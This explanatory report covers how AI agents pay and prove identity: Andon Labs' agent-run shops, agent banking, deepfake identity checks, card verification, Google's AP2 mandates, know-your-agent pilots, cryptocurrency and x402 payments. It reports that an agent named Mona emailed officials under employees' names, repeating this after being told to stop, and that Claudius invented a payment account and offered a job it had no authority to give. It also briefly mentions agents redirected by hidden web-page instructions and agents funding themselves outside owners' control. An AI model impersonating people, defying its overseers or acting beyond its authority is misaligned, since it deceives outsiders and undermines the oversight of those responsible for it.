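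Once it had these things, Luna found painters on the review site Yelp, gave them instructions by phone, paid them and left a review, bzh.life reports. It also registered the shop for rubbish collection and arranged a security system. None of this required a new identity check on the agent, because Andon Labs had lent its identity once and the agent could use it with one supplier after another. The agent therefore depends on people mainly at the start, and a check when an account opens won't necessarily catch problems that arise six months later.

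In the first phase of the office shop, Claudius told customers to pay into an account it had made up. It also sold metal cubes at a loss and turned down $100 for a six-pack of Scottish soft drinks that sold online for $15. At one point it claimed to have signed a contract in person at the cartoon Simpsons family's address, and promised to deliver goods while wearing a blue blazer.

Some of the later mistakes could have had legal consequences. Claudius offered an employee a job as a security officer at $10 an hour, although it had no authority to hire anyone and the wage was below California's minimum. Claudius and a second agent, which acted as its chief executive, were also ready to fix a price for onions months in advance, until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. If either deal had gone through, the company behind the agents would have had to deal with the problem,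 because the agents could not have been sued or fined.

Andon Labs carries this risk because it legally employs Luna's staff. etailment reports that the company has had to intervene several times because Luna did not reliably follow employment law. When Luna recommended dismissing a worker who had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, people reviewed the decision and carried it out. Luna did not recall its own attendance policy until Andon Labs prompted it to look.

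The San Francisco store has probably lost more than its remaining budget suggests. Five months' rent at $7,500 a month is $37,500, and etailment puts the cost of running the AI at about $20,000, which brings the total to about $57,500. The store can have spent only about $60,000, made up of the $40,000 missing from its budget and the $20,000 it earned. That leaves almost nothing for stock, painters and the two full-time workers mentioned by Fortune (2026), so Andon Labs presumably paid some of these bills separately. One of the clerks told IEEE Spectrum that it was "almost like I'm running the store", with an AI that has a checklist, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

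Most of Mona's errors were in ordering supplies. It bought 120 eggs for a café without a stove, and it placed ten orders with one supplier in 48 hours, wasting $106 on delivery fees. More worryingly, it wrote to the alcohol licensing authority under the name of an Andon Labs employee, reasoning that officials would answer a human faster. After Andon Labs told it to stop, it did so again under another employee's name.

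Mona got one permit without using a person's name, because the Swedish police accept applications for outdoor seating through an online service that did not require BankID, the electronic identity that Swedish banks issue to their customers. The police sent back Mona's first application, which included a sketch of the street that Mona had made without ever seeing it. Simon Willison, a software developer who quotes the episode (Willison, 2026), objects that such experiments take up the time of officials and suppliers who never agreed to take part. He wants a person to approve any action that affects outsiders. This rule would also have caught the emails to the licensing authority, but it would remove much of the autonomy that Andon Labs is trying to test.

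These businesses are good evidence of what a willing backer must provide, but weaker evidence about agents without one, since none of them had to find a backer. They also don't show a lasting limit on how well agents can trade. Claudius improved considerably with better tools and newer models, although Wall Street Journal reporters talked it into giving away its entire stock when Anthropic let them test it. In September 2026 Andon Labs opened a waiting list for Pion, the platform behind its experiments, which gives agents access to email, phone and banking. Through Pion, other companies will be able to lend their identities to agents in the same way.

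### Whose name is on an agent's bank account?

Several firms now advertise banking for AI agents. One of them, the American financial technology company Meow, launched what Meow (2026) calls the first platform that lets agents open and manage business bank accounts "on behalf of users". According to *Meow Lets AI Agents Open and Run Bank Accounts*, a description of the service by the venture capital fund Archetype, the legal account holder is still a person or a verified business, because US banking law requires it.

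Meow's marketing pages differ on whether an agent can complete KYC itself. Meow's *AI Agents Can Now Open and Run Your Business Bank Account* lists "complete KYC" among the things an agent can do. Meow's *Why Every Bank Account Will Be Opened by an AI Agent* has the agent "help you complete" it, which is more accurate because the agent can collect and submit the information, but the bank is checking the owner. EMARKETER's *AI agents could make opening—and switching—bank accounts easier* reports that the agent can also form the company that will hold the account, and that the service is currently aimed at businesses.

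Once the account is open, an agent can now issue cards, pay contractors and send invoices within limits that the owner sets. By default it cannot move money on its own, according to The Paypers' *Meow Technologies rolls out agentic banking platform for AI agents*. An owner who relaxes that setting takes on more risk, but can still keep the agent's money in a separate account. If that account holds $500 and has no overdraft, a bad order paid from it can cost at most $500 immediately, although the agent might still commit its owner to pay more later.

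Anchorage Digital, a US bank for digital assets, is testing a similar service. Its *Agentic Banking* argues that stablecoins, cryptocurrencies meant to hold a fixed value, "still need a bank behind them". The company has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells those banking services, but its pitch assumes that agents will still need a bank.

### AI-generated documents and faces

All of this assumes that the person the bank identified exists. In November 2024, FinCEN warned banks that reports of suspected deepfakes, meaning realistic images, video or audio made with AI, had increased since 2023. Many described fake identity documents used to get past identity checks. FinCEN noted that banks had often discovered the fakes when they re-examined the documents a customer had used to open an account, so some fakes had evidently passed the first inspection.

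The alert did not say how many. An earlier, broader FinCEN analysis found that about 1.6 million suspicious activity reports filed in 2021, or 42% of the total, involved identity in some way. They covered $212 billion in transactions. But most of that year's reports predate today's image generators, and a report is only a suspicion. In 2023, Hong Kong police said that a group had used eight stolen identity cards to make 90 loan applications and register 54 bank accounts, and had used deepfakes to get past facial recognition at least 20 times.

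FinCEN recommends stronger login security and live checks in which customers confirm their identity by video or audio, though it acknowledges that live checks can fail too. NIST, the US standards institute, revised its digital identity guidelines in 2025 and now tells providers to look for forged media and for video that did not come from a real camera. In a December 2025 report, the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, treated deepfakes as a threat to remote customer checks.

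None of these bodies has published how often AI-generated identities pass the check, so nobody outside the banks can say how reliable it still is. Even a fake identity that passes only secures an open account. Later monitoring may still flag that account, and goods bought with it must go to a real address.

### The EU Digital Identity Wallet

A bank doesn't have to judge photographs of documents if the government confirms the customer's identity electronically. Under a 2024 regulation, every EU member state must offer at least one digital identity wallet, a phone app that stores verified identity data and other credentials, such as a driving licence, by late December 2026. The wallet is free for individuals, and using it is voluntary. Banks and other firms that must use strong authentication have until about the end of 2027 to accept it.

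The rollout is likely to be uneven. Germany, for example, plans to launch its wallet in early January 2027, just after the deadline. A country can also meet the deadline with an app that few people have installed, so banks will need their existing checks for some years.

When someone uses the wallet to open a bank account, the bank receives data with a digital signature that it can verify. A forger would need the issuer's private key, not just a convincing picture of a passport. The wallet also lets its holder disclose only what a transaction requires. For example, a shop selling alcohol could confirm that a buyer is over 18 without learning their name or date of birth.

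The regulation provides wallets for people and for legal entities such as companies, but not for agents. It also requires that data sharing remain under the user's sole control, so an agent that reaches an identity check should have to stop and ask its owner. This protects owners much less if they have got used to approving the agent's requests without reading them, and a bank that receives valid data has no obvious way to tell whether the owner read the request.

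## How payments are verified when software places the order

A bank that has verified a customer must still check each payment from the account. For an online card payment, these checks can show that the buyer knows the card's details or controls the cardholder's phone. They do not show who will receive the goods, because card networks have no part in the delivery.

### From card details to chargeback

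Suppose the agent's owner buys the $400 laptop herself. The shop asks for her card number, security code and billing address, and its bank (the acquirer) sends them through the card network to the issuer. The issuer compares the security code with its records. In some countries, including the US and the UK, it can also compare the numbers in the billing address, such as the house number and postcode. If something doesn't match, the shop can still go ahead with the sale. A thief who knows the billing address passes the address check even if the laptop is being sent to a different address.

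The issuer's software also scores the payment for fraud risk, using the amount, the shop and the cardholder's past spending. If the shop uses 3-D Secure, the card networks' system for authenticating online buyers, the issuer receives details of the device and the order as well. The issuer may accept the payment without contacting the cardholder or ask her to approve it, typically in her banking app. For most online payments that a customer initiates, EU law requires two of three factors: something she knows, such as a password; something she has, such as a phone; and something she is, such as a fingerprint. Some small or low-risk payments are exempt.

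If the issuer authorises the payment, it reserves $400 on the account. The shop usually collects the money when it ships the laptop, and settlement between the banks takes a few days. The cardholder can still dispute the payment, often for up to 120 days, and the dispute may end in a chargeback.

The last column of this table assumes that a thief placed the order.

| Stage | What a pass shows | What it leaves open | Who usually bears the loss |
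|---|---|---|---|
| Address and security-code match | The buyer knows the card's details | Whether the buyer is the cardholder | Merchant |
| Issuer's risk score | The payment resembles the cardholder's usual spending | Whether a thief is imitating that spending | Merchant |
| 3-D Secure or EU two-factor check | The buyer controls the cardholder's phone or another registered factor | Whether someone tricked the cardholder into approving | Issuer |
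| Authorisation | The account is open and has enough money or credit | Whether the cardholder agreed | Merchant, unless 3-D Secure shifted the loss |
| Settlement | The merchant has its money | Whether the cardholder will dispute the payment | As at authorisation |
| Chargeback | One side had the better evidence under the network's rules | Where the goods are now | Whoever loses the dispute |

According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier*, US law typically caps cardholders' losses from unauthorised payments at $50 on a credit card and at up to $500 on a debit card if they give adequate notice. The issuer refunds the cardholder first, and can then recover the money from the acquirer, and ultimately from the merchant, unless the merchant can prove that the cardholder authorised the payment. A successful 3-D Secure check normally leaves a fraud loss with the issuer, but it doesn't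 protect a merchant that sends a broken laptop or doesn't send one.

### Why an agent's order looks like fraud

Fraud software tends to flag a purchase made at 3 a.m. from a cloud server with none of the usual signs of a person using a website, though this is routine for an agent working overnight. The example comes from Lev Brodsky of the payments firm FinteqHub, quoted in *Know-Your-Agent Testing Targets Agentic Payment Fraud* (Daly, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine expects merchants to block agents with their existing fraud tools until there is an accepted way to prove that the cardholder authorised the purchase.

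A simple calculation shows why. Say a shop pays $360 for the laptop and sells it for $400. An honest order earns $40, while a fraudulent one costs the shop $360. If a fraction f of automated orders is fraudulent, accepting them all is profitable only if

40 × (1 − f) > 360 × f

which means that f must be below 10%. (Chargeback fees would lower the threshold further.) A shop that can't tell honest agents from thieves' bots should refuse both once fraud exceeds that level, even if most of the orders are genuine. If it could recognise the honest agents, it could accept their orders and refuse the rest.

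Two-factor rules depend on a person being available to approve the payment. An agent can pass the request to its owner, as ChatGPT Wallet does for each purchase, but then it can't buy anything while the owner is asleep. EU rules also tie the approval to a specific amount and payee, and an owner who asks for the cheapest suitable laptop under $400 hasn't specified either one.

European shops can charge a customer's card in her absence, for example for a subscription, if she passed the two-factor check when she signed up. The shop initiates these payments under an existing agreement with her. A shopping agent, by contrast, acts for the customer and may choose a shop she has never used, so it's unclear how far this precedent applies to purchases by agents.

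Many owners give the agent their own login. NIST's *Back to the Future* describes this as a common pattern that leaves gaps in accountability. The shop or bank may be unable to tell the agent from its owner, so it records the purchase as hers even if she never saw it.

### A $400 limit under Google's AP2

According to Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on agentic payments and the emerging regulatory landscape* (2026), four major standards for agent payments emerged within a year, each at a different layer of the payment. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, focuses on proving what the owner allowed. Its first version used the Intent and Cart Mandates described earlier. The current version, set out in *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has a Checkout Mandate for the goods and a Payment Mandate for the money. Either mandate can be open, setting conditions for a future purchase, or closed, approving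 a particular one.

Suppose the owner will pay at most $400 for a laptop and doesn't want the agent to ask her again. In simplified form, the process works as follows:

1. The agent drafts an open Checkout Mandate describing the laptop and an open Payment Mandate that sets the $400 limit and lists the shops and card it may use. Both contain the agent's public key, so another agent can't use them, and they should expire as soon as the task allows.
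2. A "trusted surface", meaning a screen run by ordinary code instead of an AI model, shows the owner these conditions. She approves them, for example with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface returns the signed mandates to the agent.
3. The agent finds a laptop for $389 including delivery. The shop sends it a signed checkout with the product and price.
4. The agent creates closed versions of both mandates and signs them with its own key. Each contains a hash of the checkout, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the checkout.
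5. The agent sends the open and closed Payment Mandates to the credential provider, the firm that supplies the payment details. This firm checks the signatures, the shop and the amount, then releases a credential for this purchase.
6. The agent sends the shop this credential and both Checkout Mandates. The shop checks that the hash matches its own checkout and that the laptop meets the owner's conditions. Its payment processor checks that the credential belongs to this purchase and asks the issuer to authorise the payment.
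7. The shop and its processor return signed receipts, which also record any refusal.

If delivery raises the price to $412, the credential provider must refuse in step 5. AP2 requires ordinary rule-based code, not an AI model, to make that decision. In *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, a note published by the International Monetary Fund, Davidovic and Tourpe (2026) recommend more generally that agents propose payments and that fixed rules decide whether a payment goes ahead and settle it. They argue that an AI model can respond differently to the same request, whereas a payment system has to be predictable.

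The $400 limit applies to each purchase, so two $389 laptops would each satisfy it. AP2 forbids the agent from presenting another open mandate unless it has received a rejection for the previous one. But the specification also treats an AI agent as a potential attacker, so a credential provider has good reason to keep its own record of used mandates. AP2's *Payment Mandate* lets the owner set a total budget for repeated purchases, such as weekly groceries.

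A valid mandate doesn't oblige anyone to accept the order. AP2 lets any party demand further approval through 3-D Secure, according to its *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, and a merchant that is unsure what the owner wants can require her to confirm. A shop and an agent's platform can also make mandates compulsory by agreeing to use AP2 under the Universal Commerce Protocol, Google's standard for connecting shops with agents. The protocol's *AP2 Mandates* (2026) then requires the shop to refuse any order without a Checkout Mandate, so the agent can't avoid the checks by leaving the mandate out.

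How much a mandate proves depends partly on who signed it. AP2 accepts either the owner's credential or a signature from an agent provider that is on a trusted list. If the provider signs, the shop relies on the provider's assurance that the owner approved. The checkout may include a delivery address, but AP2 doesn't establish who lives there.

### Tokens from OpenAI and Stripe, Visa and Mastercard

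The Agentic Commerce Protocol, developed by OpenAI and Stripe, standardises the checkout. The agent's platform opens a session with the shop, which replies with prices and delivery options. Once the buyer confirms, the platform obtains a payment token that works only at that shop, for a limited time and up to a maximum amount, which could be $389 for the laptop. These limits mean that anyone who stole the token could do little with it. However, the platform requested the spending limit, so it is weaker evidence of the owner's wishes than a mandate she signed.

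Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol mainly helps shops recognise the agent. The agent signs its requests to the shop, much as in Web Bot Auth, and indicates whether it is browsing or paying. It can also send details that help the shop recognise a returning customer.

Mastercard's card token identifies the agent and, according to Davis Wright Tremaine, links it to the customer's account and the permission she gave. If the agent misbehaves, the issuer can cancel its token without replacing her card. Mastercard has since added Verifiable Intent, which, like AP2, is meant to preserve evidence of what the customer authorised.

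These schemes can work together. A shop could use Visa's signature to recognise an agent and use an AP2 mandate to check what the agent's owner allowed. But a small shop may not want to support several schemes for the few orders that agents currently place.

### Know your agent in late 2026

Payment firms are starting to apply the "know your agent" (KYA) approach. At a forum in September 2026, Zhuoqun Bian of Ant Digital Technologies said that a bank needs to know who the agent is, whom it belongs to and who authorised it (Gordon, 2026, *Know your agent*). Each network currently has its own way of checking this, so an agent's developer may have to repeat a similar process several times.

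On 10 September, Reuters reported that Ant International, Mastercard and Visa had begun working on a common framework. Business Wire's *Ant International, Mastercard and Visa Initiate Collaboration on Know-Your-Agent Interoperability* (2026) lists three parts: linking each agent to a verified operator, cardholder or organisation; shared requirements for certifying agents; and continuous monitoring of their transactions. Each network would keep its own verification process and power to refuse a payment. The announcement contains no specification or timetable, and the companies promise only to "explore opportunities to work towards common principles". The work covers payment systems in Singapore and runs through a platform convened by the country's central bank, according to The Next Web's *Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up on ID checks*.

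In two pilots reported in November, agents took part in transactions or tests of them. In the first, Visa worked with BILL and Billtrust, which provide payment software to businesses. An agent starts paying an approved invoice, Billtrust authenticates the agent using Visa's protocol, and BILL completes the payment. In the second, an agent for the South Korean card company Hyundai Card managed euros in an account at Kinexys, J.P. Morgan's blockchain unit. When the agent requested a currency exchange, Kinexys checked its identity and a signed mandate. Kinexys's own agent could then carry out the trade, refer it to a person or refuse it.

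Neither pilot tests the laptop purchase very well, because both involve businesses with an existing relationship and neither requires an agent to choose an unfamiliar shop or have goods delivered. Daly gives no transaction volumes or fraud rates for either. He judges that both pilots are far from letting agents select vendors, negotiate terms and complete transactions on their own.

Figures for use outside pilots also need care. PYMNTS's *Why It's Time to Know Your Agent* (2026) repeats a claim by the head of Socure, a company that sells identity checks, that AI-driven traffic to US retail sites had risen 805% in a year by Black Friday 2025 and that agents drove more than $22 billion in online sales worldwide. "Driving" a sale may mean only that a chatbot recommended a product that a person then bought. Bain's estimate of 0.4% of e-commerce transactions is more relevant here. The $3 trillion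 to $5 trillion figure in the September announcement is a projection for 2030.

Government standards are at an earlier stage. In February 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a NIST project on how organisations should identify their agents, limit what they can do and link their actions to a person. It is a concept paper, so it consists mostly of questions, such as how to give an agent only the access it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will do. The project would start with agents inside companies, where the company controls both the agent and the systems it uses. It would leave for later the external agents from untrusted sources, which pose most of the problem for shops.

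*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the paper received more than 600 formal responses. In November NIST was still inviting comments, according to *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a page from its cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE. (SI stands for "super intelligence", the page's current term for AI.) For consumer agents, NIST points to work by the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for login standards, on credentials that tie an agent to its user, which NIST considers to be in its early phases. Google has also handed AP2's further standardisation to FIDO.

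### Who pays when a valid mandate produces an unwanted order?

Suppose the agent buys its owner a $389 laptop from a shop that doesn't accept returns, and the laptop has a German keyboard she doesn't want. Every signature is valid and the price is within her limit. If she disputes the payment, AP2's records can show what the shop offered, what she approved and what the agent signed, but not what she told the agent, because AP2 doesn't cover how the agent turns a conversation into a mandate. If she asked for an English keyboard and the agent left that out of the mandate, the signed record supports the shop.

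She could have caught the omission in step 2, but only by reading the screen carefully. NIST warns that people learn to click "allow" without thinking when agents ask for approval too often. Criminals already exploit this habit by sending login requests until the target accepts one. People might consider each request more carefully if agents asked less often, but each mandate would then have to cover more.

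Merchants have a strong case that they shouldn't bear this loss. They delivered what they offered, and a mandate gives them the proof of authorisation that card networks require. Target's terms already keep it from bearing the loss, even without a mandate.

Issuers can similarly argue against refunding their customer, because fraud protection covers payments the customer didn't authorise, not ones she regrets. An issuer can still choose to cover the loss, perhaps to attract customers, as American Express does for incorrect AI purchases. Issuers may be less keen on mandates if the networks treat a mandate like a successful 3-D Secure check, which normally makes the issuer bear fraud losses. An issuer would then want to know whether its cardholder signed the mandate or an agent provider signed it for her.

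Existing law does not settle whether an unwanted purchase by an AI agent is unauthorised. Under US debit card rules, a payment is unauthorised if another person makes it without the consumer's actual authority and she gets no benefit from it. This generally excludes payments by someone she gave her card or login to. It is unclear whether software, or the company operating it, counts as such a person, and whether an unwanted laptop is a benefit. Credit card rules also consider apparent authority, which helps a shop that had no reason to doubt the agent. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, as of late 2025 courts had not applied the common law of agency to autonomous AI systems.

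In their IMF note, Davidovic and Tourpe point out that most payment law assumes each payment traces back to an instruction from the account holder, while a mandate gives advance permission for payments the account holder hasn't seen. They also find that existing rules make it hard to distinguish unauthorised use from user negligence when an agent makes something up and sends money to the wrong place. They don't offer a rule for dividing the loss, but they suggest that the law recognise verifiable mandates, that people approve high-value or high-risk payments, and that card networks create dispute procedures for agent purchases that make clear who is liable. Waiting for approval can disrupt automated payments.

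AP2 is meant to provide evidence that helps payment networks settle liability, but its specification doesn't cover how to resolve a dispute. Visa and Mastercard can therefore largely decide who is liable through their chargeback rules, as long as they respect consumer law.

The gap is narrower than it may seem. If the laptop never arrives or doesn't match its description, the owner can use the ordinary chargeback process whether or not an agent ordered it. If the price exceeds the limit, the credential provider should have refused the payment, so there is a good case for making it cover the loss. It is harder to decide who should pay when the shop delivers what it promised and the agent stays within its limits, but the owner still gets something she didn't want. This can happen when a criminal hides instructions to the agent on a web page, because the agent's signature on the resulting order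 is still valid.

The agent's developer is often best placed to prevent such mistakes, but a chargeback moves money only between the cardholder, the issuer, the acquirer and the merchant. The card system cannot make the developer pay unless the developer also fills one of those roles or agrees by contract to cover errors.

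## How far cryptocurrency removes identity checks on physical goods

Cryptocurrency largely lets AI agents pay without a human identity, because a cryptocurrency payment, unlike a card payment, need not lead back to someone a bank has identified. Someone still has to put money in the wallet and someone has to receive the parcel, and most of the remaining identity checks happen at those two points.

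### A wallet without a name

A cryptocurrency wallet is essentially a private key, a random number so large that nobody else will pick the same one. Software uses the key to generate an address, which works like an account number, and anyone can send money to it. The software spends the money by signing a transfer with the key. The computers that run the network check that the signature matches the address and that the address holds enough money. No institution opens the account, so nobody asks who controls it, and an agent can create a wallet in under a second.

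In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, a paper on AI systems that could support themselves, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that such systems would rely on cryptocurrency partly because an agent has no legal identity to show a bank but can hold the key to a cryptocurrency wallet. They add that nobody can disable a wallet at the protocol level. This is true, but the issuer of a stablecoin can freeze the coins at a particular address. Circle, which issues the dollar stablecoin USDC, has done this to comply with sanctions.

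Many agents don't hold their own keys. Some companies manage wallets for their customers' agents and top them up from a single treasury, an arrangement that *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes as ordinary. These companies have records of which customer each wallet belongs to.

### How money enters the wallet and reaches the seller

| Route | Who may collect a name | Whose name it is |
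|---|---|---|
| Into the wallet: bought on an exchange | The exchange, before it sells the coins | The account holder's |
| Into the wallet: sent by another person | The sender's exchange or bank | The sender's |
| Into the wallet: earned | The client or the platform that pays | Whoever holds the account |
| To the seller: directly | The seller, from the order form | The recipient's, usually unverified |
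| To the seller: through a processor | The processor | The merchant's, and sometimes the payer's |
| To the seller: by gift card | The card seller and the shop | The name on the order, usually unverified |

People usually fund a new wallet through an exchange, a firm that sells cryptocurrency for ordinary money. In the US and the EU, an exchange must identify its customers much as a bank does. An owner who wants her agent to buy a $400 laptop with stablecoins would open the exchange account herself, buy the coins and send them to the agent's wallet. The exchange keeps a record of where they went. If a friend sends the coins instead, the exchange has identified the friend, and the friend presumably knows why the owner asked for them.

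A shop can accept cryptocurrency directly by giving the buyer a wallet address. Most shops would rather have dollars, so they use a processor that takes the cryptocurrency and pays them in ordinary money. Processors verify the merchant, and some also ask the payer for identification when the amount is large. Since June 2025, Shopify has let merchants accept USDC this way through Coinbase and Stripe, with payouts in local currency by default.

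There doesn't seem to be a reliable figure for how many sellers of physical goods accept cryptocurrency. In January 2026, PayPal and the National Cryptocurrency Association, an industry-backed group, reported that 39% of the US merchants they surveyed did. Both have an interest in a high figure, and the survey included businesses that don't ship anything. Merchants that accept cryptocurrency may also receive few payments in it, since only around 1 to 2% of US adults in the Federal Reserve's household surveys for 2023 and 2024 had paid for something that way. The share of shops that regularly ship goods paid for in cryptocurrency is therefore probably far below 39%.

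Intermediaries can let customers spend cryptocurrency at shops that don't accept it. With Crossmint's *Worldstore Agent*, a customer pays in USDC for products from Amazon, and the software arranges shipping "to real addresses". Amazon doesn't accept cryptocurrency, so someone presumably still pays it in ordinary money from an ordinary account. The customer avoids a bank's check by relying on an account that someone else opened, much as Luna relies on Andon Labs.

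Gift cards are probably the biggest gap in payment checks, because they turn cryptocurrency into something mainstream shops accept. The Paypers' *Cryptorefills enables x402 payments for AI agents at checkout* reports that agents can now use USDC to buy gift cards, phone credit and eSIMs (downloadable mobile plans) from a Dutch company. According to Base's *Bitrefill Plugin*, the documentation for a rival's service, the buyer needs no account with the seller. The shop that accepts the gift card still has its own login, fraud checks and delivery records, and retailers often treat gift cards as a fraud risk because thieves also use them.

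### What the law requires in late 2026

Under the "travel rule", a firm that sends money for a customer must pass details of the sender and recipient to the next firm. In the US, the rule covers transfers of $3,000 or more, and FinCEN has said since 2019 that it applies to cryptocurrency firms. A 2020 proposal would have lowered the threshold considerably for transfers across US borders, but FinCEN has withdrawn it, according to Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan*. The EU's version has covered cryptocurrency transfers of any size since the end of 2024. Only firms have to comply, so the EU's checks don't cover direct transfers between personal wallets, as the Turkish news article *AB'nin yeni kripto kurallarında Bitcoin'e dokunmadı* explains.

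The GENIUS Act, which became law in July 2025, is the first US federal framework for stablecoins. It takes effect on 18 January 2027, together with a rule from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The rule covers matters such as reserves and redemption but leaves money laundering and sanctions to separate rules, according to National Law Review's *OCC Issues Final GENIUS Act Rule*. Those separate rules were still proposals on 5 November 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *OCC Finalizes GENIUS Act Rulemaking*. Two weeks later, *FDIC, Treasury Send Stablecoin Rules For White House OK* (Keely, 2026) reported that regulators had sent money-laundering standards for final approval.

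The April 2026 proposal would treat stablecoin issuers as financial institutions, apply the travel rule to them and require them to be able to block and freeze transactions. It would take effect 12 months after regulators finalise it, according to National Law Review's *FinCEN and OFAC Propose AML/CFT Sanctions Framework for Payment Stablecoin Issuers* (2026), so it is unlikely to apply before late 2027.

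A June proposal would require stablecoin issuers to check identity only for services they provide directly to consumers. *Treasury, agencies propose KYC rule for stablecoin issuers* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that the agencies provisionally rejected a "global" requirement as unfeasible. If the final rule follows the proposal, an agent could receive USDC from its owner and spend it at a shop without Circle identifying either of them. The main identity check would still take place at the exchange that sold the coins. The CLARITY Act, a wider bill on cryptocurrency markets, failed to advance in the Senate in September, according to Legal 500's *Blockchain And Digital Assets News And Trends* (2026), so US exchanges still operate under older rules for money transmitters.

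The EU is going further with a new anti-money-laundering regulation, which takes effect on 10 July 2027, according to International Banker's *One Rulebook, One Supervisor* (2026). It will bar banks, other financial institutions and cryptocurrency firms from keeping anonymous accounts. Mondaq's *New Limit To Large Cash Payments And Prohibition Of Anonymous Instruments* adds that the ban covers accounts that conceal transactions through "anonymity-enhancing coins", often called privacy coins. AMLA, the EU's new anti-money-laundering authority, has finalised three sets of technical standards that specify what firms must do.

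These rules also do not cover the purchase itself. Realtid's *EU sätter stopp* reports that cryptocurrency firms must fully check customers who make one-off transactions of €1,000 or more and must identify customers even below that amount, but that people may still hold privacy coins themselves. Mondaq explains that because the regulation caps cash payments to traders at €10,000, traders in goods will no longer need to carry out money-laundering checks unless they sell precious metals, jewels, cultural goods or other high-value items. A laptop shop will therefore be exempt even if it takes cryptocurrency directly.

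### How much a public ledger gives away

Most cryptocurrencies record every payment on a blockchain, a public ledger that shows the amount, the time and the addresses involved, but no names. In *A Fistful of Bitcoins* (2013), Sarah Meiklejohn and colleagues showed that one can learn a lot from a few known addresses. They made 344 transactions with exchanges, shops, gambling sites and other services, including purchases of physical goods such as coffee, silver coins and a used CD. Each transaction revealed an address belonging to a known business.

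The researchers then used two rules to find more addresses with the same owner. First, if several addresses jointly fund one payment, the same person or business probably controls them all. Second, Bitcoin gives change, as a shop does when someone pays for a $20 item with a $50 note, and the change often goes to a new address that also belongs to the payer. Starting from 1,070 addresses they had labelled by hand, they could identify the owners of about 1.8 million.

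The second rule can produce serious errors. An early version merged an exchange, a payment processor and the drug market Silk Road into a single cluster, so the researchers tightened it. The method identified businesses, not their customers, but several of those businesses were exchanges. An authority that can demand an exchange's records can often work out who made a payment.

Steven Goldfeder and colleagues found in *When the Cookie Meets the Blockchain* (2017) that at least 53 of 130 merchants that accepted Bitcoin passed payment details to a total of at least 40 advertising and analytics companies. Some merchants send the Bitcoin address. Others send only the price, but a company that knows the time of the purchase can convert the price to Bitcoin and search the ledger for a payment of that amount. If it also has the shopper's name or email address from the order form, it can connect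 the payment to a person. After linking two purchases by the same shopper, it could often find the rest of her wallet, even if she had used a service that mixes her coins with other people's. The researchers noted that a company could do all this years later with data it had already stored.

Tracing cryptocurrency payments has since become an industry, and in 2024 a US federal court admitted address clustering as evidence in the Bitcoin Fog trial, over the defence's objection that nobody had established its error rate. Some browsers now block many of the trackers that Goldfeder and colleagues studied. An agent that orders through a shop's programming interface may not load those trackers, but the shop still sees the order and the payment.

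Agents' stablecoin payments also need different tracing methods. On Base, a blockchain that Coinbase developed, a wallet normally spends from one address with a running balance, so Meiklejohn's two rules don't apply. Ling and colleagues instead grouped wallets by who had first funded them. For example, a single funder had supplied 337 wallets, which made 31.6 million payments to one recipient. That recipient sent the funder back 98.34% of the $415,765 it received.

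Public data was enough to trace this money almost to the dollar, but a shared funder doesn't prove that one person controls all the wallets. If a company funds thousands of customers' agents from one treasury, an investigator can use the ledger to trace a payment to the company, but only the company's internal records can show which customer placed the order.

### What agents buy through x402

The most widely used system for agents' stablecoin payments is x402, which Coinbase created and Cloudflare helped to develop. It takes its name from HTTP status code 402, "Payment Required", which the web's designers set aside in the 1990s and hardly anyone used. A purchase works roughly as follows, as *Sybil-Resistant Service Discovery for Agent Economies* (2025) describes:

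1. The agent requests something from a website, such as a company's sales figures.
2. The website replies with code 402 and its terms, including the price.
3. The agent signs a payment authorisation with its wallet key and sends the request again.
4. The website, or a firm called a facilitator, checks the signature and has the payment recorded on the blockchain. The facilitator typically pays the network fee.
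5. The website sends the data along with details of the payment.

No step requires a name. If the agent is buying data, the exchange is complete in step 5. If it is buying a laptop, the website can only send an order confirmation at that point, and it needs an address before it can ship the laptop.

Estimates of how much agents spend this way vary widely, partly because they are easy to inflate. Ling and colleagues counted 136.7 million payments on Base between September 2025 and June 2026, worth $44.1 million. By number, they classed 21.2% as fictitious, mostly wallets paying themselves, and 63.8% as payments within a group of linked wallets. The remaining 15% were worth $12.8 million. They could trace only $187,861 from outside such a group to a service named in a public catalogue. That figure is a minimum, because some genuine services aren't listed. Since facilitators cover the network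 fees, Ling and colleagues estimate that anyone could reproduce the entire count for about $356,000 in fees.

A study that Visa commissioned with the data firm Artemis excludes the wash and test activity it could identify. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* reports 109.6 million x402 payments totaling $15.0 million from May 2025 to April 2026. Visa describes the average payment as a fraction of a cent, but these totals imply about 14 cents, so it may have meant the typical payment. The Defiant's *Visa's Sheffield Pegs Adjusted x402 Volume at $19M* gives a higher total from the same collaboration and reports that about 4,000 wallets account for roughly 90% of the spending.

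The number of payments peaked in late 2025 and then fell, according to *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (2026). CryptoSlate's *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap holding AI agents back* reports that the value of payments fell about 77% from the peak, but that their number recovered to 2.89 million a month, at an average of $0.52. That comes to about $1.5 million a month. An unsigned article, *AI agents are starting to buy things. But how much?*, gives a similar $1.6 million after filtering, and contrasts it with the $24 million Bloomberg reported for the same 30 days.

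Agents seem to spend most of this money on data and computing. The unsigned article mentions web scraping at one cent per query, browser sessions, generated images and sales leads, and CryptoSlate lists data, computing and access to other software. None of these sources gives a figure for physical goods. If agents had spent the entire $1.5 million on goods at $50 per order, that would be about 30,000 parcels a month worldwide, and the true number is probably a small fraction of that.

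### Agents that earn their own money

An agent that earned its own cryptocurrency would not need an owner with an exchange account. Qu and colleagues count an agent as self-funding when its expected revenue, E[R], at least covers its operating costs:

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

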